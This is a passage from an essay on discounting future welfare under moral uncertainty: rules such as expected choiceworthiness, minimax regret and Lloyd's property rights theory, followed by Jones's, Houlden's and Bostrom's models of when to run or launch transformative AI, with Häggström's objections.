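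This describes well how people often feel about their descendants, but it doesn't give the planner a figure, such as 10%, to calculate with. Makins accepts that ambivalence calls for a different response from uncertainty. People can also be torn without being uncertain. A mother with one kidney to give and two sick children may be certain that each has an equal claim on her.

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the reference site Arbital, identifies what is right with what a person would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge has only lemonade, you bring lemonade because you expect he would want it if he knew. Nobody can fully work out the result of this process for a whole set of values. But the planner's present mind determines that result, so she can be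 right or wrong about it, as she can about the number of grains of sand on a beach. Lenman's account is similar, except that in Arbital's her judgement is a belief that can be true or false. A Humean can accept much of this, since two people might reflect equally well and end up with different values of ρ.

The planner's 10% then means that she thinks there is a one in ten chance that she would settle on ρ = 0 after reflection. This assumes that reflection would lead her to one answer, which it might not. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments endorsed different principles depending on the order in which they had read some cases. If she is like them, there may be no single answer to what she would want, and her 10% can only mean something like the share of sensible ways of reflecting that would lead her to zero, which she can still be unsure about.

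### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

If a survey found that 10% of economists favoured ρ = 0 and 90% favoured 3%, its percentages would match the planner's, but each economist might be certain. An official who had to choose one rate on their behalf would need to be fair to them, and could reasonably hold a vote. The planner has nobody to be fair to and just wants to avoid doing something badly wrong.

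Writers on discounting often treat the two cases together. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) suggest that a planner who tries to represent society may be unsure about values because its members disagree. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal think that some disagreements about welfare over time will never go away, and propose ways of combining the rival theories.

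As with γ, other people's opinions about ρ can be evidence of the correct value only if there is one. If there isn't, the planner can still learn from their opinions what she might conclude on reflection, provided they think as she does. In either case, her confidence in a view doesn't have to match the share of people who hold it.

### Acting on the likeliest view

The simplest rule, which MacAskill and colleagues call My Favorite Theory, is to act on the theory one is most confident in. The planner is most confident in ρ = 3%, so she chooses the earlier programme.

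This rule depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the planner decides that 3% was too precise and spreads her 90% evenly over the fifteen rates 2.5%, 2.6% and so on up to 3.9%. Each now gets 6%, so her favourite is ρ = 0, with 10%. She must therefore switch to the later programme, although she is still 90% confident that it is worse. The same could happen to a planner who took her confidence levels from Drupp and colleagues' survey, where zero was the most common answer but most experts gave a higher one.

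Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, count two theories as one if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they give different verdicts. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have very little confidence in any theory, including their favourite. For example, even discount rates of 2.5% and 2.6% give different answers about some possible projects.

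A better version of the rule is to choose the option that is most likely to be right. The planner would then choose the earlier programme however she divided up her 90%. But this version still ignores how much is at stake, as an example by Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, makes clear. Someone has 51% confidence in one theory and 49% in another, and three options with these values:

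| Option | First theory (51%) | Second theory (49%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

Most people would choose option B over option A, even though A is the most likely to be the best and B is certain not to be. B is nearly as good as the best option on both theories, while A has a 49% chance of being terrible.

### Averaging over theories

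MacAskill and colleagues think one should normally choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is correct. To find its expected choiceworthiness, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's confidence in that theory and adds up the results, as in the last column of Lloyd's table.

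To do this for the two programmes, the planner needs to put ρ = 0 and ρ = 3% on one scale. Suppose she counts a unit of welfare today as 1 on both. Welfare a hundred years from now then has a weight of 1 if ρ is zero and 0.0498 if ρ is 3%, so its average weight is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0498 = 0.145

The later programme is worth 145 on average and the earlier one 100, so she should choose the later one even though she thinks it is probably worse. The later programme would have the higher average value whenever her confidence in ρ = 0 was above about 5%.

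Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject this kind of hedging. They argue that what someone ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident she is in it. On their view, if ρ should be 3%, the planner ought to choose the earlier programme, whatever her doubts. Weatherson supports this by comparing morality with prudence. In his example, Bob knows that great art does not move him, but he thinks looking at it might still make his life go better. It seems odd to insist that he must therefore visit a gallery.

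MacAskill and colleagues answer that the visit takes time Bob could spend on something he enjoys. They change the case so that he has two equally quick and easy ways home, one of which passes beautiful buildings. Since he might gain something from that route and can't lose, it seems sensible for him to take it. This is persuasive for this case, but hedging is easiest to justify when it sacrifices nothing, and the planner's hedge loses about 50 units if ρ should be 3%. She also can't act on Harman and Weatherson's view, even if it is correct, because she doesn't know which theory is true.

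In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen raises a different objection, that one cannot plausibly take account of moral and empirical uncertainty at the same time. MacAskill and colleagues reply that his argument needs a dominance principle, a rule for preferring options that do at least as well in every relevant case. They think someone who is unsure how averse to risk she ought to be has no reason to accept his version of this principle. A planner who is unsure about γ is in that position, because γ sets her aversion to risk.

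The most serious difficulty is that a theory with very high stakes can determine the choice, however little confidence one has in it. The planner's average weight on future welfare never falls below 0.1, so 1,001 units of welfare in a million years outweigh 100 units today, if the people concerned are certain to exist. If her confidence in ρ = 0 were one in a million, a future benefit would still outweigh a present one if it were more than a million times as large. Some theories count certain acts as infinitely wrong. MacAskill and colleagues admit that someone who gives such theories any credence may find that the average is undefined for every option she has.

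They reply that empirical uncertainty raises the same problem, since one should not give zero probability to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter. They expect any solution for empirical uncertainty to work for uncertainty about values too, though they don't think anyone has found a wholly satisfactory one. This is a fair defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it doesn't help a planner who has to choose this year. She may have to set her own minimum level of confidence and ignore any theory that falls below it.

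### Putting two theories on one scale

The planner's calculation assumed that a unit of welfare today has the same value whether ρ is zero or 3%. Neither theory implies this, because each only specifies how its own values compare with each other, just as each utility function with a given γ does. Comparing the sizes of differences in value across theories is called intertheoretic comparison, and here it determines which programme ranks higher.

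Suppose she instead counts a unit of welfare in 2126 as 1 on both theories. If ρ is 3%, a unit today is then worth about 20, and the earlier programme is worth 2,009. Its average value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2,009, or about 1,818, against 1,000 for the later programme. The earlier programme now comes out well ahead, even though neither her confidence in each theory nor what either theory implies about the two programmes has changed.

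Which scale is right may depend on why someone discounts. If she thinks that claims fade with distance in time, then people today have full claims and people in 2126 have reduced ones, so it makes sense for the theories to agree about people today. If she instead thinks that we owe something extra to those close to us, a reason Mogensen considers, then everyone has the basic claim and people today have more on top, so the theories should agree about strangers in the distant future. In a discussion of theories that forbid lying, MacAskill and colleagues suggest that someone unsure how to compare theories can divide her confidence between the possible comparisons. If the planner does this, she needs to give only about 5 of her 90 percentage points to the second scale for the weighing to favor the present.

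One might conclude that comparing the theories is hopeless, and give each an equal say. A simple method is to scale each theory so that the gap between the two programmes is exactly one. The later programme is then better by one unit if ρ is zero and worse by one unit if ρ is 3%. On average it is worse by 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, so the present wins. The table shows the three methods together:

| What the planner treats as equal on both theories | Gap if ρ = 0 | Gap if ρ = 3% | Average gap | Winner |
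|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of welfare today | 900 | −50 | 45 | 1,000 units later |
| A unit of welfare in 2126 | 900 | −1,009 | −818 | 100 units now |
| The gap between the two programmes | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 100 units now |

The gaps show how much better the later programme is than the earlier one.

When theories can't be compared in any other way, MacAskill and colleagues would scale them so that their values have the same variance, a standard measure of how spread out numbers are. With only two options, this makes the gap in value between them the same size under each theory. With more options, the result can depend on ones that nobody would choose. Suppose the planner is 40% confident in ρ = 0. With only the two programmes to consider, the present wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding the option of burning the money, which produces nothing, could change that result.

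The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) stays at about 450 if ρ is zero but rises from 25 to 41 if ρ is 3%. Rescaling therefore shrinks the gap between the two programmes only if ρ is 3%, and the later programme now wins by 0.80 to 0.74. It is strange that being able to burn the money changes which programme is better. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account can rank options inconsistently from one choice to another.

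Equal variance also has a drawback in this case. ρ = 0 and ρ = 3% differ only in the weight they give to a date, yet scaling the gaps to one discards the information that a mistake loses 900 units in one direction and 50 in the other. But anyone who uses that information has to defend treating today's welfare as the common measure, because the figures above depend on it.

### Minimising the largest regret

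DeCanio and colleagues avoid assigning probabilities to the theories by using a rule called minimax regret. An option's regret under a theory is how much worse it is than the best available option if that theory is correct. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the planner counts today's welfare as 1 on both theories, the largest regret is 900 for the earlier programme and 50 for the later one, so she should choose the later one, whatever her confidence in each theory.

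Their study applied this rule to climate policy. They combined six climate models with seven social discount rates, from 1% to 7%, and found the best path for cutting emissions under each of the 42 combinations. Adding a policy of doing nothing gave them 43 policies to compare. The regret of a policy was the extra cost it would impose, in present value, if a particular combination turned out to be correct. The rule selected a discount rate of 2% and kept warming below 2°C above the 1900–10 level under most of the weightings of costs and damages they tried.

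The range from 1% to 7% covers uncertainty about growth as well as about values, so the study does not isolate ρ. It also compares present values across discount rates, which amounts to treating a dollar today as equally important at every rate. That probably helps explain why the answer is near the bottom of the range. A loss of $1 a year forever has a present value of $100 at 1% but $14 at 7%, so mistakes tend to look larger at low rates. Minimax regret does not require probabilities, but it still requires intertheoretic comparison.

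The main objection is that every view on the list has the same influence, whether the planner finds it plausible or barely possible. If she considers only rates of 2% and 3%, the largest regrets are 35 for the earlier programme and 50 for the later one, so she chooses the earlier one. If she adds 1% to the list, the earlier programme's largest regret rises to 268 and she has to switch. DeCanio and colleagues can reply that the rule is meant for people who cannot defend any particular probabilities, and that choosing a range is easier than choosing a single rate. That is reasonable, but a planner who is 90% confident in 3% does have probabilities, and she would have to ignore them to follow the rule.

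### Giving each theory a share

Lloyd starts with the example of a woman who plans to give away most of her earnings. She is 60% confident in a theory on which global health is by far the best cause, and 40% confident in one on which helping future generations is. Splitting the money 60:40 seems natural, but none of the rules above supports this, except by coincidence. If, on each theory, a pound does five times as much good in the favoured cause as in the other, she maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to global health.

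Lloyd's property rights theory does support it. One imagines that each theory has an owner who is certain it is true, and gives each owner a share of the resources in proportion to one's confidence in the theory. The owners may spend their shares as they like or trade with each other. With £100 million to divide between the present and 2126, the planner would spend £90 million on the present and £10 million on 2126.

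Trade matters when there is more than one thing to divide. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who has to decide how to use her working life and where to donate. The owner who cares about future generations most wants her to do climate research, and the owner who cares about global health most wants her to donate money. Each starts with a share of her time and a share of her money, and they trade some of one for the other. Both get more of what they want than if each had kept an equal proportion of everything.

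When the options can't be divided, as with the planner's two programmes, each owner's chance of deciding matches one's confidence in that owner's theory. The owners can replace this lottery with another option if both prefer it. In Lloyd's example with options A, B and C, a lottery between A and C is worth almost nothing on average to either owner, while B is worth 9 to both, so they would settle on B. The planner's two owners have no such compromise, which leaves them with a 90:10 lottery, and that sounds like an irresponsible way to choose public policy.

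Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explored a related idea in 2019, in which imagined representatives of the theories bargain over what to do, with more leverage for theories one is more confident in. The result depends on what would happen if they failed to agree, and there is no fact about that, since nobody is really bargaining. Lloyd also objects that bargaining puts risk-averse theories at a disadvantage. Suppose that in the 60:40 case the health theory is risk-averse, and ranks getting 36% of the money for certain equal to a 60% chance of getting all of it. One version of the bargaining rule then gives it only about half the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness.

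Splitting in proportion may be just a habit. People offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while people offered one bond fund and four share funds often put four fifths into shares, which can hardly be rational. Lloyd replies that his intuition about the 60:40 split survives reflection much better than the similar intuition about investments. He also thinks that moral and empirical uncertainty differ enough that a bad response to one can be a good response to the other.

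It is harder to decide whether the size of the stakes should count. The planner's £10 million for 2126 reflects her 10% confidence in ρ = 0, but not how much is at stake under that theory. Anyone who thinks the 900 and the 50 can be compared will find the sum too small, while those who think such comparisons are meaningless will see avoiding them as an advantage.

### Why the average discount rate falls

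If the planner averages over theories and counts today's welfare as 1 on both, she discounts in a way that neither theory supports. The table shows her average weight on welfare at different dates, and the constant yearly rate that would produce the same weight:

| Years from now | Average weight | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.767 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 0.301 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.145 | 1.9% |
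| 200 | 0.102 | 1.1% |
| 500 | 0.100 | 0.5% |

The rate falls because she averages weights, not rates. Averaging the rates would give 2.7% at every date, and a weight of only 0.067 after a hundred years. But the weight based on 3% shrinks towards nothing while the weight based on zero stays the same, so ρ = 0 supplies 69% of the average weight after a hundred years and 98% after two hundred. The most patient theory she takes seriously therefore determines nearly all the weight she gives the distant future. A group behaves similarly, as the household of Constantine and Patience did. Heal and Millner, in *Discounting Under Disagreement*, show that when people with different rates share a resource efficiently, the rate that represents the group approaches the lowest rate among them.

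Martin Weitzman made this effect well known in *Gamma Discounting* (2001). He asked more than 2,000 economists which discount rate to use for climate policy. The average of their answers was about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3%. Their answers roughly fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, which gave the method its name. It has nothing to do with the curvature γ. If m is the average rate and s the standard deviation, the average weight on a benefit t years away is

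(1 + ts²/m)^(−m²/s²)

With Weitzman's rounded figures, a benefit in a hundred years has a weight of about 0.12. Discounting at a constant 4% would give it 0.018, so the spread of opinion alone makes the benefit nearly seven times as valuable. Delaying it by another year would reduce its value by only about 1.2%.

Weitzman's economists gave social discount rates, r, so their answers combined forecasts of growth and investment returns with views about ρ and γ. The answers also reflect disagreement among many people rather than one person's uncertainty. Averaging their weights makes sense if each answer is a reasonable guess at a single correct rate. It makes less sense if the economists wanted different things, because it is then unclear why the most patient should have the most influence over the distant future. DeCanio and colleagues reject the approach for another reason. They oppose dealing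 with this uncertainty by settling on any single rate.

A falling rate can also lead to the broken plans that Strotz described. Suppose the planner can set aside a fund that will produce either 100 units of welfare in 2126 or 130 units in 2146. Today these are worth 14.5 and 16.2 to her, so she plans to wait for the 130. If her successors in 2126 have the same doubts and do the same calculation, the two options will be worth 100 and 77 to them, so they will take the 100.

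Only the scale changes in this example; everyone's confidence in the two theories stays the same. In 2026 the planner counts welfare in 2026 as 1 on both theories, and in 2126 her successors count welfare in 2126 as 1 on both. Her successors could stick to the plan by keeping the 2026 scale, but they would then have to act as if they were 69% confident in ρ = 0 when they are only 10% confident. So the planner's choice of a common measure affects both which programme she prefers and whether her plans will last.

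### Planners who expect to change their minds

The rules so far take the planner's confidence in each theory as given and combine the theories from outside her preferences. Millner's *Non-dogmatic Social Discounting* (2020) builds the doubt into each planner's own preferences. A dogmatic planner assumes she will always hold her present view of how to weigh the future. A non-dogmatic planner also has a definite view, but she admits she may come to hold another and gives weight to what her future selves would think good. Millner proved that non-dogmatic planners who disagree today will still agree on the discount rate for the very distant future.

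A simplified version shows how this works. One planner starts with Stern's ρ of 0.1% and another with the 3% that Nordhaus used in 1994. Each judges a future by adding this year's welfare to her judgement of everything from next year on, which she discounts at her current rate. But she expects a 2.5% chance each year of switching to the other's view, or about one change every forty years, and she judges next year's future by whichever view she will then hold. The table compares their weights on welfare a hundred years from now:

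| | Starts with ρ = 0.1% | Starts with ρ = 3% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither expects to change | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Each expects to change every 40 years | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.7 |

The two planners disagree about next year, which one discounts at 0.1% and the other at 3%. But each expects to move between the two views over time, so after a century her starting view hardly matters, and both discount each further year at about 1.2%. This rate lies between their original rates, whereas Weitzman's averaging would bring it down towards the lower one.

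Millner used the values of ρ and γ from Drupp and colleagues' survey. In *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (2020), Jaakkola and Millner applied the idea to the social cost of carbon, the value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Estimates differ by orders of magnitude, partly because people disagree about how to weigh different times. When planners allowed for a change of view once every forty years, the range of recommended values became 4.6 times narrower. The published version (2022) reports a fivefold narrowing.

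How much the planners agree depends on how often they expect to change their views. If the two in the example expected to switch only once in four hundred years, their weights after a century would be about 0.77 and 0.10, and their long-run rate would be 0.3%. People have little evidence about how often they would revise such a view, and committed planners may put the chance of revising it close to zero.

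It also matters why a planner expects her values to change. In Arbital's article, a hypothetical pill makes people think murder is right. Someone offered the pill should not conclude that taking it would make murder acceptable. Likewise, a planner who expects to care less about 2126 because she will be tired or worn down by lobbyists has no reason to give that future opinion any weight today. She does have a reason if she expects to change her mind because she will understand an argument she has not yet heard. Non-dogmatic planners therefore need to judge which possible changes of mind would be improvements, and two planners who disagree about ρ may well disagree about that too.

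## What models of transformative AI say about curvature and time

Curvature and time preference also matter for decisions about transformative AI, which climate economists never had to consider. Transformative AI would change the economy and human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It might make people far richer and healthier, or it might kill everyone. Several economists and philosophers have built models that weigh these possibilities. These models require values for γ and ρ, as well as probabilities that nobody knows.

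### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines a society that can run an AI for as many years as it likes. Every year of running it makes consumption grow at a rate g, but also carries a chance h of killing everyone. To keep things simple, all the danger and all the growth come at the start. Either everyone dies at once, or everyone consumes c₀e^(gT) for ever, where c₀ is today's consumption and T is the number of years the AI runs. Death counts as zero utility, so expected welfare is

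e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

The first factor is the chance of survival. The last is one person's utility multiplied by the number of people, N, and divided by ρ to add up all future years. N and ρ scale every option equally, so neither affects the best T.

Suppose consumption has reached c, and society is considering whether to run the AI a little longer. Per year of running, it would lose h × u(c) on average through the risk of extinction and gain g × c × u′(c) through growth. It should continue as long as the gain is larger than the loss, which means as long as

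u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life provides utility u(c). Dividing by u′(c) converts that utility into goods, and dividing by c expresses those goods in years of consumption. So society should run the AI until the value of a year of life equals growth divided by yearly risk.

A year of life becomes more valuable in these terms as people get richer, because extra goods lose value while being alive does not. Jones starts from American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption, so he sets the value at 6 today and chooses the constant in the utility function to match. If c is consumption relative to today's, the value is 6 + log c when γ = 1 and 7c − 1 when γ = 2.

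If growth is 10% and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, society should stop when this value reaches 10. With γ = 1, log c must rise to 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years and involves a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, consumption only has to grow by 57%, which takes four and a half years and involves a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and the advice depends on them as much as on γ. At a yearly risk of 2%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so society should never turn the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. At 1.5%, a society with γ = 1 should run it for less than seven years and accept a 9.5% chance of extinction. The 33% and the 4% are therefore not reliable estimates of how much risk is acceptable, but comparing them is useful because both come from the same assumptions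 about AI.

The advice also depends on income. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and so would accept more risk. At a 2% yearly risk of extinction, an average American with γ = 2 should refuse the AI. For someone with the same utility function who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. She would want the AI to run for more than five years, at a 10% total risk of extinction. They agree about the facts and have the same γ, but they cannot both get what they want, because the AI either runs or does not.

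### Growth without AI, and pausing for safety

The first model assumes that nobody gets any richer once the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, changes this by letting consumption grow at 2% a year without AI and by letting the danger arrive gradually. Extinction then destroys a future that would have improved anyway, and AI adds only the difference between the two growth rates. With g₀ for growth without AI and γ = 1, the rule becomes to run the AI until a year of life is worth

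(g − g₀)/h − g₀/ρ

At 10% growth and 1% risk, this is 8 − 0.02/ρ. Society should run the AI for 16 years if ρ is 5%, for ten years if ρ is 2%, and not at all if ρ is 1%. Time preference now matters a great deal. A more patient planner should run the AI for less time, because they care more about the later generations who would have been rich without it. In one of Houlden's own examples, with γ just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

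Houlden also asks whether society should wait six months if safety research during that time would lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. He assumes the AI produces 30% growth. Waiting delays this growth, so it reduces welfare in most of his cases. It helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the research lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, however, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses are only around 0.4%.

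His figures for the best length of a pause need more caution. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made his program settle for solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected program recommended a pause in some cases where the original had recommended none. Anyone who had used the first results to argue against pausing would have been relying on a coding error, not a disagreement about values.

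### A single gamble

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk. Society either adopts AI permanently or never uses it, and adopting it may kill everyone immediately. The risk cutoff, d*, is the highest chance of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile under a given utility function. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once in a "singularity".

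The welfare sum now needs an effective discount rate, which is ρ minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births and deaths come in because a year's total welfare depends on how many people are alive. In the main case this rate is 2%. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so it never passes a ceiling of 7. Having 7 units for ever is worth 7/0.02, or 350. From this one has to subtract the shortfall, 1/c, which shrinks as people get richer:

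- With 2% growth, the shortfall is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325.
- With 10% growth, it is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7.
- With a singularity, there is no shortfall, which leaves 350.

Society should accept the gamble if the chance of survival times the total with AI exceeds 325. For 10% growth, d* is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. For a singularity, it is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. Infinite consumption is hardly better than fast growth because ordinary growth soon brings people close to the ceiling.

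The table gives the cutoffs that Jones reports, including cases in which AI also halves the death rate:

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and adds that much of economics concentrates on γ above 1. He is judging values of γ by what they imply in a particular case, as Dasgupta did when he used the savings test against Stern. His objection should trouble someone who chose γ = 1 because it seemed moderate. She could dismiss the singularity case because infinite consumption is physically impossible, but she would still have to accept about a one-in-three risk of extinction in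 exchange for 10% growth.

Halving the death rate matters so much when γ is 2 or 3 because the ceiling limits how good each year can be, while longer lives add more years. Jones says that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". In the example with γ = 2, halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of 7 units a year forever from 350 to 467. A planner with high curvature should therefore care far more about whether AI will cure diseases than about how rich it will make people.

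### When patience favours the gamble

In this model, whether caring more about the future makes a planner more careful about extinction depends on what AI offers. The next table gives the cutoffs for a singularity with γ = 2. Jones reports the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from his formula. The rate in the first column can be negative even when ρ is positive. For example, if ρ is 0.55% and births add 1% to the population each year, the rate is 0.55% − 1% = −0.45%.

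| ρ minus the birth rate | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 0 | 4.8% | 52% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |

If AI only makes people richer, most of its benefit comes early. People in 2226 will be near the ceiling with or without it, so AI does little for them, but they lose everything if humanity dies out. Discounting the future less gives them more weight and lowers the cutoff. The cutoff would fall to zero if the effective discount rate did.

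The birth rate stays the same in this model, so halving the death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster per year for ever. The gain compounds, and a patient planner gives great weight to the distant years when it has become very large. In the last row, 7 units for ever are worth 1,273 at the old death rate and 14,000 at the new one.

The 91% figure therefore depends mostly on population. Jones anticipated this concern and also considered a world in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. If there is no discounting and AI doubles lifespans, twice as many people are alive at any moment, and a planner who adds up welfare accepts a risk of up to 50%. This supports his main point that patience need not make a planner cautious, but it also shows that the cutoff depends on how the population responds. The effective discount rate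 in the 91% case is only 0.05%, so close to zero that small changes in it greatly change total welfare. A planner who cares how well people's lives go, but sees no value in there being more people, has no reason to accept either figure.

### What would be best for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people now alive and asks when they would benefit from the launch of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of his illness, since everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

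In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people of that age die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

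This is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% threshold leaves out several considerations, some of which Bostrom adds later. It assumes an enormous medical success. If that success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and ignores the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Finally, it treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. With a ρ of 3%, 40 more years have a discounted value of about 18 years and 1,400 more years have a value of about 33, so the threshold falls to 44%. Time preference therefore cuts the threshold by more than half, although it had no effect in Jones's first model.

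In this model, ρ describes how a person weighs the years of her own life, so one cannot simply use its value in the climate debate, or use a value from that debate here.

### Why the two values of γ cannot be compared

Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already expect to have. He applies the same formula as before to a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years of life instead of her consumption. Drawing on studies in health economics, he sets γ at 0.26. The γ of 2 in *The A.I. Dilemma* applies to consumption, so the lower value here doesn't imply that Bostrom assumed people hardly mind risk.

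The two numbers measure different things. Jones adds up utility year by year, so at a steady level of consumption and without discounting, twice as many years are exactly twice as good. Jones's planner therefore has a γ of zero by Bostrom's measure. The people in Bostrom's model are more cautious about gambling with years of life. If someone were offered a gamble that would either double her remaining years or kill her at once, with γ = 0 she would accept if her chance of surviving was above 50%. With γ = 0.26, it would have to be above 60%.

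A γ of 2 would make no sense for years of life. The formula would give immediate death a utility of minus infinity, so a person would refuse any risk of dying now, however small the risk or large the reward. But people accept small risks of death when they have surgery or drive to work.

A curvature of 0.26 changes the simple threshold much less than time preference does. Without time preference, this curvature lowers the threshold from 97% to 93%. With a time preference (ρ) of 3%, it lowers the threshold from 44% to 35%.

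### How long to wait

If safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous each year, people now alive face a trade-off. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some of them die while they wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If research reduces the risk at a steady rate r, Bostrom's formulas imply that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

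(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has reached about 19%. If research instead halves the risk every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, launching at once is best, because waiting achieves too little. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace.

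Time preference can either lengthen or shorten the wait. The table shows the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year:

| Quality of life after a successful launch | ρ = 0 | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

If life becomes longer but no better, the extra years lie far in the future, and discounting reduces their value. A failed launch would take away years that are close, so an impatient person wants more safety first. If life also becomes better, every year of waiting postpones the improvement, which an impatient person dislikes. Bostrom says that discounting speeds up the launch once the improvement is large enough. In this example, that happens when life becomes only about a quarter better.

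In a more detailed version, researchers may learn fastest once they can study the finished system. The best policy is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for some months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This result depends on his assumption that progress on safety is rapid just after the system exists. He also notes that waiting would do much less harm if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. With such treatments and a ρ of 1.5%, people might sensibly wait a long time for a dangerous system to become safer.

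As in Jones's first model, people's interests conflict. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the wait further. An 80-year-old may prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, but young people also care about their parents, so Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out.

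### Objections to counting only the living

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this approach in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", which, he says, lets Bostrom reach reckless conclusions and then say they only show where one perspective leads. Häggström thinks a writer is responsible for which questions he publishes on first, particularly if superintelligence may arrive before he gets to the others.

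The paper states its limits clearly. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which includes future generations, for later work, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong, such as moving research to secret military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. This answers the charge that he hides his assumptions. But he ends with practical advice, and policymakers are likely to remember the advice better than the limits.

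One can estimate how much the restriction matters. Suppose future generations would have F years of life for each person now alive, and that superintelligence either kills everyone or makes no difference to them. A planner who counts all years equally should then launch now, as opposed to never, only if the risk is below

1,360 / (1,400 + F)

The threshold is 10% if humanity would otherwise last another 12,200 years at its present size, and 0.14% if it would last a million years. The threshold rises again if the planner thinks superintelligence would also benefit later generations or protect them from other dangers, as it did when AI reduced the death rate in Jones's second model. Still, simply counting more people can turn a decision that looks good at a risk of 97% into one that looks bad at less than 1%.

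Häggström also objects that Bostrom reduces what people want to their own well-being. Many people want humanity to continue, and hardly anyone would accept even a 1% risk of everyone's death in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses concern for others only when the others are already alive. Häggström anticipates the reply that people's first reactions are confused and would change after reflection, and he calls it paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects a version that accepts a 95% chance of killing people in order to lengthen their lives.

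Häggström's last objection is about who decides. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. No choice of γ or ρ would fix this, because both describe how good outcomes are, and people can have a right to refuse a gamble that would be good for them. Bostrom's own comparison with surgery supports this, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest.

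### Growiec and Prettner's much lower cutoffs

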